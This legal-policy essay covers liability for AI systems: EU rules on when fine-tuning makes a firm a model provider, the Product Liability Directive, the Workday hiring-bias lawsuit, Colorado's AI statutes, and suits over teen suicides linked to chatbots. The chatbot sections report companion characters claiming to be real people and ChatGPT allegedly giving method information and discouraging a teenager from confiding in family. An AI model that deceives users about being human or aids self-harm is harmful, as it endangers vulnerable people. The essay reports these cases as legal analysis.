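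Both laws could also face a federal challenge. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to fight state AI laws in court, and asked for draft legislation that would override many of them. Overriding SB 53 or the RAISE Act would still take an act of Congress or a court ruling, because the order itself could not repeal them.

### When fine-tuning makes a firm the provider

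A firm that builds on a model may also change it, most commonly by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The Act suggests that a firm that does this can become the provider of a new model, but doesn't specify how much the model has to change.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

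Suppose the triage software firm downloads an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each parameter and each token:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24. The firm has 200 million tokens of past triage notes and trains the model on them three times, which makes 600 million tokens:

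6 × 70 billion × 600 million = 2.5 × 10^20 operations

This is about 0.004% of the original computation. The firm would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, so it does not become the model's provider. It is still the provider of the triage assistant and has whatever duties apply to that system.

If the firm didn't know and couldn't estimate how much computation the original model took, it would use a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10^23 operations, still about 130 times what the firm used, or a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk.

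A firm that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the firm must also assess risks and report incidents. When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through the developer's own service, control of the parameters may help determine, under the guidelines, whether the customer or the developer made the modification.

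The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". This gives small companies certainty, but the amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour has changed. Research cited by Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* found that most of the improvements it studied raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Another study found that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training.

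In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the one-third computation threshold but adding a second test, called consequence scanning. The modifier would also have to consider who could suffer if the changed model went wrong. A firm that found a major new risk would become a provider however little computation it had used. They give the example of a company that fine-tunes a capable model on hate speech and offers it as a chatbot. Without the second test, potentially nobody would have to assess the danger that the fine-tuning added, because the original developer did not do the fine-tuning, the modifier is far below the threshold, and a chatbot is not automatically a high-risk system.

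The second test would catch cases that a computation threshold misses. Its weakness is that the modifier carries out the scan and has an incentive to find nothing serious. The test would also add little for the triage assistant if that already counts as a high-risk system, since the firm would then have to assess the whole product. The proposal matters most for products outside the high-risk categories.

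### Liability for faults that appear after the sale

The AI Act does not provide compensation for injured people, but from this month they have a stronger claim in the EU under the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). The directive, which each member state has to write into national law, covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including software that runs on the supplier's computers. The injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. In technically complex cases, a court can presume the defect or the causal link.

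Suppose the triage firm starts selling its assistant in January 2027 and a wrong ranking injures a patient. The firm is liable as the manufacturer of the finished product. The model's developer is also liable, as the maker of a component, if a defect in the model made the assistant defective. The patient can claim the full amount from either. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the assistant's design or in the firm's instructions to the developer. American law gives component makers a similar defence.

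The directive is stricter about faults that appear later. Manufacturers have traditionally been able to argue that a product was sound when they sold it. Under the directive, a software maker can't use that defence if the fault comes from an update it controls, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates itself or through another firm. If the developer changes its hosted model in March and the interpreter problem begins then, the developer can't defend itself by showing that the model worked in January.

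The developer could still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. This standard is objective, so a developer can't use its own failure to look as a defence. The directive doesn't order anyone to monitor, but it discourages ignorance more reliably than American law on warnings after the sale does. Customers also have some responsibility, because a manufacturer is not liable for the lack of an update that it supplied but the owner chose not to install.

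A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market also becomes a manufacturer, but it is not liable for faults in the parts it didn't change. Hacker and Holweg argue that "substantial modification" should have the same meaning in product liability law as in the AI Act, so that every new provider is also a new manufacturer, and vice versa. This would be simpler, but courts may not agree. The Commission says that its guidelines, including the one-third threshold, apply only to the AI Act, so a court could find that fine-tuning with 0.004% of the original computation was substantial because it made the model more dangerous.

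The difference could matter a great deal to a company that retrains a model and supplies it to others to build on, but it matters little to the triage firm, which is already liable as the maker of the assistant.

The directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside commercial activity. If the triage firm builds a volunteer's model into its assistant, the firm, not the volunteer, is liable for the model's defects. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a large company gives a model away in the hope of selling cloud services around it, because supplying a free model may still be a commercial activity.

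Many of the harms discussed so far fall outside the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property and data. It does not cover a borrower who loses money because a bank's assistant gave her the wrong repayment figure, or a job applicant whom a model unfairly rejects. They have to use other national laws, which often require them to prove that a particular firm was at fault.

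The Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to make that easier, but withdrew it in 2025. If a company had broken a duty meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the directive would have let courts presume that the breach caused the harm. Hacker and Holweg want to revive the proposal, and in October 2026 Jahangir described renewed calls for liability rules after several incidents involving AI agents. Members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, had spoken publicly about gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's work on technology, maintained that the AI Act was sufficient for the risks from autonomous agents.

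The AI Act lets regulators fine a company, but a borrower still has to show which of several firms caused her loss, and those firms hold all the evidence.

### Finding out whose fault it is

To tell whether a fault came from the original model or from a modifier's changes, Hacker and Holweg suggest that the two firms run the same tests on both versions and compare the results.

For the triage assistant, they could make two versions of 1,000 invented notes about patients with chest pain, identical except that one version mentions an interpreter. Suppose the original model rates 10 patients too low in each version, while the fine-tuned model rates 10 too low without an interpreter and 60 with one. The fine-tuning evidently introduced the problem, perhaps because nurses had underrated such patients in the old notes. If the original model had also rated 60 patients too low in the notes mentioning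 an interpreter, the fault would be the developer's. If it had rated 30 too low in those notes, both firms would have contributed.

The method needs a copy of the original model, which a developer may have replaced or withdrawn by the time someone sues. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary store of reference versions. If a developer had not deposited one, a new law would let courts presume that the fault was in the original unless the developer proved otherwise.

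Comparing the original model with the modified one can miss a developer's failure to warn. A developer may know that its model behaves well in its original form but becomes unreliable after fine-tuning on medical notes. The original would pass the test, so only the modifier would seem to be at fault. Hacker and Holweg accept that the developer can still be responsible if it failed to warn of a limitation it knew about. That exception should be broad, because the developer may have seen the same problem with dozens of other customers.

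### Duties for the developer or for the modifier

Williams and her colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, ask which of the two firms regulators should concentrate on. They focus mainly on serious dangers, such as a modifier removing the training that makes a model refuse to help with chemical weapons, but much of their reasoning also applies to everyday faults.

The main argument for regulating the original developer is that there are few such companies and they have the money, staff and computers for thorough testing. Their customers are far more numerous. By late 2023, more than 18,000 organisations were using Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models, up from about 1,000 early that year, and the service let them modify the models. Hacker and Holweg make the same point about cost, writing that "only one entity has to act at the source". This is Calabresi's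 cheapest cost avoider argument again, and it is stronger for faults that every customer inherits than for faults that arise from one customer's data.

Williams and colleagues warn that a developer answerable for everything its customers do might protect itself by forbidding useful modifications or storing their conversations for long periods. And if regulators had no power over companies that modify models, a developer could set up a separate company to do the fine-tuning it was not allowed to do itself.

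Regulating the modifier would deal with these problems. The triage firm chose the old notes and knows that hospitals will use the result to rank patients, so it can foresee dangers that the developer cannot. A regulator could also act directly against a firm that deliberately removed a safeguard.

The best reply is that many modifiers could not do what the law would require. They include individuals and start-ups as well as large companies, and they may have no access to the internals of a hosted model. If harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, a small firm may not realise it needs to test the model. Compliance costs could drive such firms out of business, and regulators would struggle to supervise thousands of them.

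Williams and colleagues would have regulators start by requiring the developer to consider how others might modify its model, work out which changes would be dangerous and put safeguards in place where it can. Modifiers would at first receive only voluntary guidance, such as to report incidents to the developer and keep its documentation up to date. The developer should tell modifiers when their changes seem to have increased the risk.

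If this proved insufficient, regulators could place duties on a modifier that knowingly made a significant change to a regulated model's safeguards, or that had some other reason to believe its changes could create an unacceptable risk, such as an explicit warning from the developer. The modifier would then have to register with the authorities and show that the risk was acceptable. A specific warning could therefore make the modifier legally responsible for acting on it, which would give developers a reason to issue warnings, and perhaps too many.

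The researchers concede that proven cases of harm from modified models are "surprisingly scarce", partly because it is hard to show that a modification was the cause. This scarcity supports their decision to wait before regulating modifiers. It is also a reason to improve incident reports now, since a report that omits whether someone had modified the model can't help show whether a modification caused the harm.

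Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, divides the duties according to which firm controls the relevant part of the system, which can foresee the harm, which benefits and which can prevent the harm. Control and the ability to prevent harm are the most useful of these criteria. They make the developer responsible for retraining a faulty model and the hospital responsible for making sure that nurses can overrule a ranking.

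The principles work less well when they point to different firms. In the interpreter example, the triage firm can foresee the harm, but only the developer may be able to repair a fault in a hosted model. Every firm in the chain benefits, so the benefit principle doesn't help to choose between them. Teichmann is too optimistic when he concludes that nobody can escape by blaming someone else. He also relies on the AI Liability Directive as a future law, although the Commission had already withdrawn it when his article appeared. The principles are more useful for dividing the work. The triage firm would test for the fault and report it, and the developer would correct it.

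### When anyone can download the model

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can no longer see how others use the model or stop them from removing safeguards. This weakens the case for relying on the developer after release. Williams and colleagues note that many of the duties they consider for developers would be impractical for open models. Teichmann attributes the lighter rules for open-source models to this loss of control.

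But the developer chose to give up that control, and it had full control until release. If it cannot correct a mistake later, it has more reason to look for mistakes beforehand, including by doing its own fine-tuning to see what fails. It can also keep publishing warnings and corrected versions. For models supplied commercially, at least, courts will have to decide whether being able to publish a new version means the developer still controls the model for the purposes of the Product Liability Directive.

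A firm that modifies an openly released model has one less good excuse for failing to monitor it, because it controls its own copy. The triage firm can keep the exact version it downloaded, compare it with its modified version, and retrain the modified version when it finds a fault, all without anyone's permission. It is therefore better placed to find and reduce risks than a firm that fine-tunes a hosted model.

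The practical objection to regulating modifiers also becomes stronger, because nobody has a list of them. A hosted model's developer can email every customer when it discovers a danger, but an open model's developer may have to post a notice on the download page. The triage firm, which visited that page once two years ago, may never see it.

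## Hiring software: Workday and Colorado's AI law

An employer can discriminate without knowing it if its screening software treats one group of applicants worse than another. The employer sees only its own applicants, often too few to reveal the difference. The software's developer may be able to compare results across thousands of employers, but it may not know which applicants were qualified or hired. In the United States, a lawsuit against the software company Workday and a Colorado statute have been attempts to make somebody responsible for finding such bias.

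### Too few applicants to tell

Suppose a program passes 30% of applicants under 40 to a recruiter, but only 20% of equally qualified older applicants. If a firm receives applications from 40 younger people and 20 older people, the program will pass 12 younger applicants and four older ones on average. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear almost half the time even if both groups had the same chance of passing. At about 22% of such firms, older applicants would do at least as well as younger ones, so the firm would have no reason to suspect anything.

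If 100 of these firms pooled their figures, they would expect to find that the program had passed 1,200 of 4,000 younger applicants and 400 of 2,000 older ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a trillion times. The developer is the obvious company to pool the figures. The example assumes that the older applicants were equally qualified, but the totals would not show this. Somebody would have to compare the applications with each job's requirements.

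Pooling results across firms can also hide bias. If the program favoured older applicants at half the firms and younger ones at the other half, the totals would look fair. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, cites Stanford research that found a tool can pass a bias audit of its overall results and still systematically screen out Black applicants. The developer would therefore need to check the results for each group of similar jobs and each large employer, as well as the total.

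### Was Workday the employers' agent?

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening software, and that all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that he says matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. Each employer saw only the applications he sent to it, so none could have seen this pattern.

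Mobley sued Workday in 2023, and the court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), he had not said whether the software applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or both. He rewrote the complaint, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main claims proceed. At that stage she had to assume his allegations were true.

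Lin explained her reasoning in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Mobley claimed discrimination by race, age and disability. Lin allowed his claims of "disparate impact", which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage, whether or not anybody intended it. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley argued that Workday was aware of its tools' effects, but that does not prove it intended them.

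Workday argued that the federal discrimination statutes did not apply to it because it was a software vendor. The statutes cover employers and employment agencies, so Mobley had to fit Workday into one of those categories.

Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency. An agency finds workers for employers, but Mobley had found the vacancies himself and encountered Workday's software only when he applied.

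Lin accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent. The statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and federal appeals courts elsewhere had held agents liable when employers delegated their traditional functions to them. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated to Workday the job of rejecting applicants or advancing them to an interview. Lin thought it made no difference that software did this job instead of a person, because otherwise an employer could avoid discrimination law by replacing an outside recruiter with a program the recruiter had designed.

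Her theory does not cover every software company. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in choosing whom to hire. The same goes for the email service that delivers the rejections.

Lin also worried about cases where only the developer knew of the bias. At a hearing, she described a developer that deliberately sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who don't know what it does. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer could succeed only if the employer knew. So if the developer were not the employers' agent, it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

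Lin asked which company performed the employer's task. If Workday did, it has its own duty not to discriminate, no matter how expert its customers are. By contrast, under the law on warnings, a court asks whether a supplier could reasonably trust its buyer to protect others.

### What Workday can see

In May 2025 Lin granted preliminary certification of the age claim as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must opt into. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley's side to notify others who might join, but did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. The group consists of people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The employer must also have received that result, unless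 the software rejected the applicant automatically.

Workday objected that employers choose whether to use its AI features, and that any effect on older applicants could vary between employers. Lin replied that in nearly every large case of this kind, some parts of an organisation show a smaller effect than others or none. Statistics can still prove the overall effect. The example of the 60 applicants supports her, since a small firm can conclude very little from finding no gap.

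The order also describes the limits on what Workday can see. Workday stores the applications, but its contracts bar it from accessing applicants' confidential personal data unless a court orders it to. It can see which customers have switched on AI features and, with a customer's consent, the skills score an applicant received. Workday said it had no way to determine applicants' ages, but Lin thought graduation dates or work history could often serve as a substitute.

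The contract terms protect applicants' privacy, but they also stop Workday, the company with the widest view, from checking for age bias. To check, Workday would need its customers' permission and either the applicants' ages or a decent estimate of them. Employers could send it only the totals for each age group, as the four health systems shared only their sepsis results.

### Workday's defence

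Sellers reports that in June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California law to cover applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly directed the conduct from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software treats signs such as employment gaps as indicators of disability. Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its technology considers only job qualifications, not protected traits, and that it tests its products rigorously. But a program that never sees medical histories can still disadvantage disabled people if it marks applicants down for years out of work, since illness is a common reason for such gaps.

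By September the plaintiffs were seeking to bring some of the claims as class actions, according to the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026). On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises Workday's arguments.

Workday calls itself a software vendor that "made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each customer decides which features to switch on and how to configure them. Recruiters and managers then decide whom to reject. The lawsuit concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Workday says two companies built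 these features and trained them on different data.

The defence is strong where the employer wrote the rule. If a hospital tells the software to reject anyone without a nursing licence, the software only applies the hospital's decision, and Lin left people screened this way out of the collective. The defence is weaker for Candidate Skills Match, which rates applicants on a scale that includes "strong", "good", "fair" and "low". The employer writes the job posting, but Workday's software works out how well the applicant's skills match it. A recruiter can read the applications rated "low", but one with 500 applications may never open them. Records of how often recruiters opened low-rated applications would be better evidence of who made the decision than the settings menu is.

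Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. It points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats a rejection as proof of bias, but it does not show that the features are harmless, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing.

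A better test would compare the gap between older and younger applicants at the two sets of employers. If older applicants did 10 percentage points worse at both, the software would probably not be the cause. If they did 10 points worse where a feature was on and two points worse where it was off, there would be much more reason to investigate the feature. Employers that switch such features on may still differ in other ways. A single employer usually has no such comparison group. The test also requires applicants' ages, which Workday says are not in the data exchanged in the lawsuit. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age or give an opinion on causation.

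Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. As of December 2026, no court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### Colorado's first attempt

While Mobley's lawsuit was still in its early stages, the Colorado General Assembly tried to assign the work by statute in *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). The bill covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans, housing and health care. It required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable discrimination.

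Developers had to give deployers documents explaining:

- the system's purpose, its foreseeable uses and the known harmful ones
- in summary, what data they had used to train it
- its known or foreseeable limitations, including risks of discrimination
- how they had tested it for discrimination and what they had done to reduce the risk
- how people should use and monitor it

Developers also had to give each deployer, as far as feasible, whatever else it needed for its own assessment, though they could withhold trade secrets. They had to summarize their systems and their risk management on their websites.

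If a developer's own testing showed that its system had probably caused discrimination, or a deployer sent it a credible report of discrimination, the developer had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general and every deployer it knew of. One employer's discovery would therefore have reached the developer's other known customers. The EU's rules for general-purpose models do not expressly require this.

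An employer needed a programme for managing these risks. It had to assess the system's impact when it introduced the system, at least once a year after that, and within 90 days of a substantial modification. It also had to review once a year whether the system was causing discrimination, and tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering any. It had to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision and let them correct wrong data and appeal.

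Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could rely on the developer's assessment instead of doing their own if they did not train the system on their own data and used it as the developer intended. They had to make that assessment available to the people affected. They still had to use reasonable care, notify applicants, and report any discrimination they discovered.

The exemption makes sense for a firm with few applicants. A yearly review of 60 applicants would have taken staff time and shown almost nothing, while the developer could test the same program on thousands. But the number of employees is a poor measure of how much evidence a firm has. A 40-person company that advertises a remote job might receive 5,000 applications, enough to find a fault that the developer had missed.

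### From delay to replacement

A law signed in August 2025 delayed the start of these duties from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law with Further Changes Anticipated* (2025). In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to stop the law on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department joined its side. StateScoop (2026) reported that Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, indicated he would not enforce the law when it took effect. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing it, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026).

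Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) on 14 May. It repeals the 2024 provisions and replaces them with a shorter set of duties for decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

| | 2024 law as passed | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's documents | Known or foreseeable limitations, and how it tested for discrimination | Known limitations, and instructions for use, monitoring and human review |
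| Changes to the system | Developer updates its public statement within 90 days | Developer notifies each deployer within a reasonable time |
| Discovered discrimination | Both sides notify the attorney general within 90 days | No duty to notify the attorney general |
| Deployer's checks | Yearly impact assessment and yearly review | None required |
| Rejected applicants | Reasons, correction of data and appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
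| Small deployers | Some may rely on the developer's assessment | No exemption |

As of 5 December 2026, the parts of the replacement in force mainly concern the rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January. The 2024 duties may still formally be law, because their repeal does not take effect until 1 January. In practice they have no force while the court order stands, since only the attorney general could enforce them. The lawsuit could also affect the replacement. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), the order lets xAI renew its challenge after the state adopts rules for the Act or for any law that replaces it. Ordinary state and federal discrimination law has continued to apply to employers in Colorado throughout.

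The signed act removed the assessments, along with the exemption that excused small deployers from them. LawFuel, a legal news site, describes a new exemption for employers with 40 or fewer staff, but the act contains no such exemption.

The replacement improves some things. Both companies must keep records for three years, and a rejected applicant can ask which version of the software the employer used, which would help to trace a fault after an update. Vivek (2026), writing for the legislature's staff in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, explains that in a case under the state's discrimination laws, the court must divide liability between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. The developer is not liable if the employer used the software in a way the developer did not intend, advertise or agree to.

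Developers and deployers can no longer use a contract to shift liability for their own discriminatory conduct to each other. Previously, a large developer could have used such a clause to make a small employer pay for bias in the developer's model. Holland & Knight (2026) thinks companies should review their AI contracts immediately because of this change.

### The incentive not to look

A claim of disparate impact does not depend on what the developer knew, which should encourage companies like Workday to test their software. But testing can also produce evidence for plaintiffs.

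Some invented figures show how strong this deterrent can be. Suppose a tool has been unfair to older applicants for five years, and their claims would cost the developer $50 million if proven. Without good data on age, the applicants have a 20% chance of proving them, so the developer's expected cost is $10 million. An internal audit that finds the bias might come out in court and raise that chance to 80%, and the expected cost to $40 million. If the developer leaves the bias alone, each year adds $10 million in new claims, or $2 million in expected cost at a 20% chance of proof. Finding and fixing the bias therefore adds $30 million to the expected cost at once and saves $2 million a year, so the developer would need 15 years to recover the cost of looking.

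An audit that found no bias would help the developer in court, so developers have good reason to run one if they are confident in their tool and the least reason if they suspect a problem. Customers can change this by refusing to buy untested software. A court can too, by making the developer hand over its data, because the applicants may then find the bias anyway. Developers can also have their lawyers commission the audit in the hope of keeping the results confidential, but a confidential audit helps employers only if the developer fixes any fault it finds.

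Knowing that customers are discriminating can also expose a developer to claims that it aided them. Lin dismissed an early version of Mobley's claim that Workday had aided discrimination by employers, partly because Mobley had not alleged that Workday knew their conduct was discriminatory. A developer that never compares its customers' results is less likely to find out.

As another side effect, her agency ruling could lead a developer to give customers more settings and remove automatic rejections so that its product looks more like a spreadsheet. Each employer would then have more control on paper, but would still have only 60 applicants from which to tell whether its settings were unfair.

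The 2024 Colorado law dealt with part of the problem by making it illegal for an employer to skip the annual review. It also said that using a system solely to test it for bias did not count as discrimination, and it presumed that a company that followed the rules had taken reasonable care. But a company that found discrimination had to report itself within 90 days, so it would have been safer to run a weak test and find nothing. The Act did not specify how many applicants a review should cover or what statistical method to use.

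The replacement removes both the duty to report problems and the duty to look for them. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) describes the result as a "reduced regulatory burden". Developers now have to disclose only "known" limitations, whereas the 2024 law also covered foreseeable ones. A developer that has never tested its software for age bias may have nothing to disclose about it. The rule on relative fault could partly make up for this if courts treat a failure to test as a fault. A developer that could have pooled the results of 100 employers should then bear more of the blame than any one employer. If courts instead focus on what each company knew, a developer that tested its software could end up worse off than one that did not.

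A statute, unlike a lawsuit, can require every developer to test before anyone is hurt. Mobley's case will be about four years old at the March hearing, and it has not yet established whether the software is biased. But his claims rest on federal laws that were already in force, while Colorado delayed its statute, stopped enforcing it and replaced it before it had required any employer to check for bias. The EU has also postponed its monitoring duties for hiring software to December 2027.

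A better statute would require the test and reduce the penalty for reporting its result honestly. For example, it could stop claimants from using a developer's audit report as evidence about past decisions if the developer corrected the fault and told its customers within 90 days. One objection is that this would make it harder for people the software had already treated unfairly to prove their cases. The protection should therefore cover only the report and not the underlying data, so that applicants could still get the scores and ages and do the analysis themselves.

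## Chatbots and agents sold to the public: no expert in between

Someone who uses a chatbot at home usually lacks the lawyers, personnel department and basic understanding of the product that an employer buying hiring software has. No professional decides whether the chatbot suits her, just as no doctor decided whether the vaccine suited each patient at the clinic where the drug company had to warn patients directly. The company behind a chatbot is often both its developer and its deployer. In that case it cannot claim that a business customer should have monitored the system, though it can still blame the user, as some companies have.

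### A companion app and a therapist who did not know about it

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, in April 2023. He killed himself the following February. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised Garcia's allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), at a stage when the court had to accept them as true.

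The characters stuttered, wrote "Uhm" and showed moving dots as if they were typing. When asked, many insisted they were real people. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024. Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones* and came to feel he was in love with one of them. Within a few months he was spending more time alone in his room and had left the school basketball team.

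His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents confiscated his phone. Five days later he found it and exchanged affectionate messages with the character moments before his death.

The therapist had the expertise but had not been told the relevant fact. Character Technologies could not have written to the therapist because it did not know the therapist existed. It could have warned parents, who would then have known what to tell a therapist. Garcia said that if she had known of the dangers, she would have kept her son off the app and looked for other help.

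The defendants replied that she had not shown that she restricted her son's use of technology or normally read warnings. Conway knew of no rule requiring a complaint to include this. The defendants could have raised the point again at trial, because in Florida a failure-to-warn claim fails if the claimant ignored the warning label or already knew the danger.

### Words, and the app that delivers them

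Strict product liability requires a product, and American courts have mostly refused to treat ideas and words as products. Parents have lost such cases over video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* books. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, and all the defendants argued that the First Amendment's free-speech protections barred the claims.

Garcia objected to the app's content, citing sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also objected to its design, saying that it did not check ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made its characters imitate people. Conway held that the app was a product as far as the claims arose from design defects like these, and not from the ideas expressed in it. She relied partly on a Florida case in which a Lyft driver had hit someone, allegedly because the company's app distracted him. That claim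 concerned how the app worked, not the information it displayed.

The line between speech and design is harder to draw for a chatbot than for a taxi app, because a character's claim to be human is speech, but the company's decision to allow that claim is a design choice. The distinction is still useful for monitoring, because a company can measure how often its characters deny being software without judging the merits of any particular story.

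Conway was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but thought it had not explained why words strung together by a language model were speech.

### Why Google stayed in the case

Google did not sell the app. Its spokesperson said that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it" (The Star, *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother over suicide*, 2025).

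Garcia gave a different account. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built the conversational model LaMDA at Google. In 2021 Google refused to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, and some employees warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. The founders left that November and launched their own app about a year later. In 2023 Google began supplying the new company with specialised computing. In August 2024 Google agreed a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired both founders.

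Conway let two theories against Google proceed. One used the component parts rule to treat Google as a supplier that had helped design the finished product. The app's use of technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, would not alone have made Google a supplier. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the product would not have existed without Google's processors. Conway contrasted this with a case in which another court had found it insufficient that a car-seat maker designed its seats together with the car company.

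The other theory was that Google had aided and abetted the sale of a defective product. That requires actual knowledge, and carelessly overlooking warning signs is not enough. Conway thought Google's internal research on LaMDA made actual knowledge plausible. She also noted that Google had tailored its services to this customer, whereas Twitter had escaped liability in an earlier case because it gave terrorists only the services it gave everyone.

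Her inference about what Google knew was generous to Garcia, because knowing that people read too much into chatbots is different from knowing that one company's app is harming children. But if Google did judge its own chatbot too risky to release and then helped another company sell a similar one, it could hardly have claimed that it didn't foresee the danger.

### What the ruling settled

Conway decided only that, if the allegations were true, Garcia would have a case on every claim except intentional infliction of emotional distress. She did not decide whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death, or whether Google had supplied any part of the app. Her reasoning may persuade other judges, but a federal trial court's ruling does not bind them.

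In January 2026 Garcia, Character Technologies and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle. No jury examined the evidence, and the settlement does not establish that anyone was liable.

Lena Kempe, a lawyer writing in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), called the ruling "a complete game-changer" and read it as treating the language model itself as a product. That reading is too broad, because Conway's holding covered only the app's design. Kempe's practical advice is better. She recommends that AI suppliers monitor how their clients use the technology and require them by contract to report uses outside the agreement. But that clause would not have required a report in this case, because a lonely teenager talking to a character for hours was using the app in the ordinary way. A useful clause would also require clients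 to report harm from ordinary use.

### What OpenAI's software allegedly flagged

Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in a California court that August. OpenAI both built the model and ran the service, so every conversation passed through one company's systems.

The Raines allege in their complaint that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. His parents say that nobody stepped in, that no safeguard ended the conversations, and that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

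They want a court to order OpenAI to verify users' ages, end conversations about self-harm automatically, and tell parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts. They say OpenAI's rules required the model to refuse to reproduce copyrighted text but asked only for extra care with suicide.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had told the chatbot he had reached out to people around him without success. It also said he had broken its terms, which barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred all users from bypassing its safeguards.

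Neither account has been established as fact. Both may have the main numbers right, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still do harm in the messages between. If OpenAI's figure is right, it supports the Raines on one point, since software that kept recommending help was responding to signs of danger. The argument from the terms of use is weaker, because a company that knows teenagers use its product cannot expect to protect them with a clause they never read.

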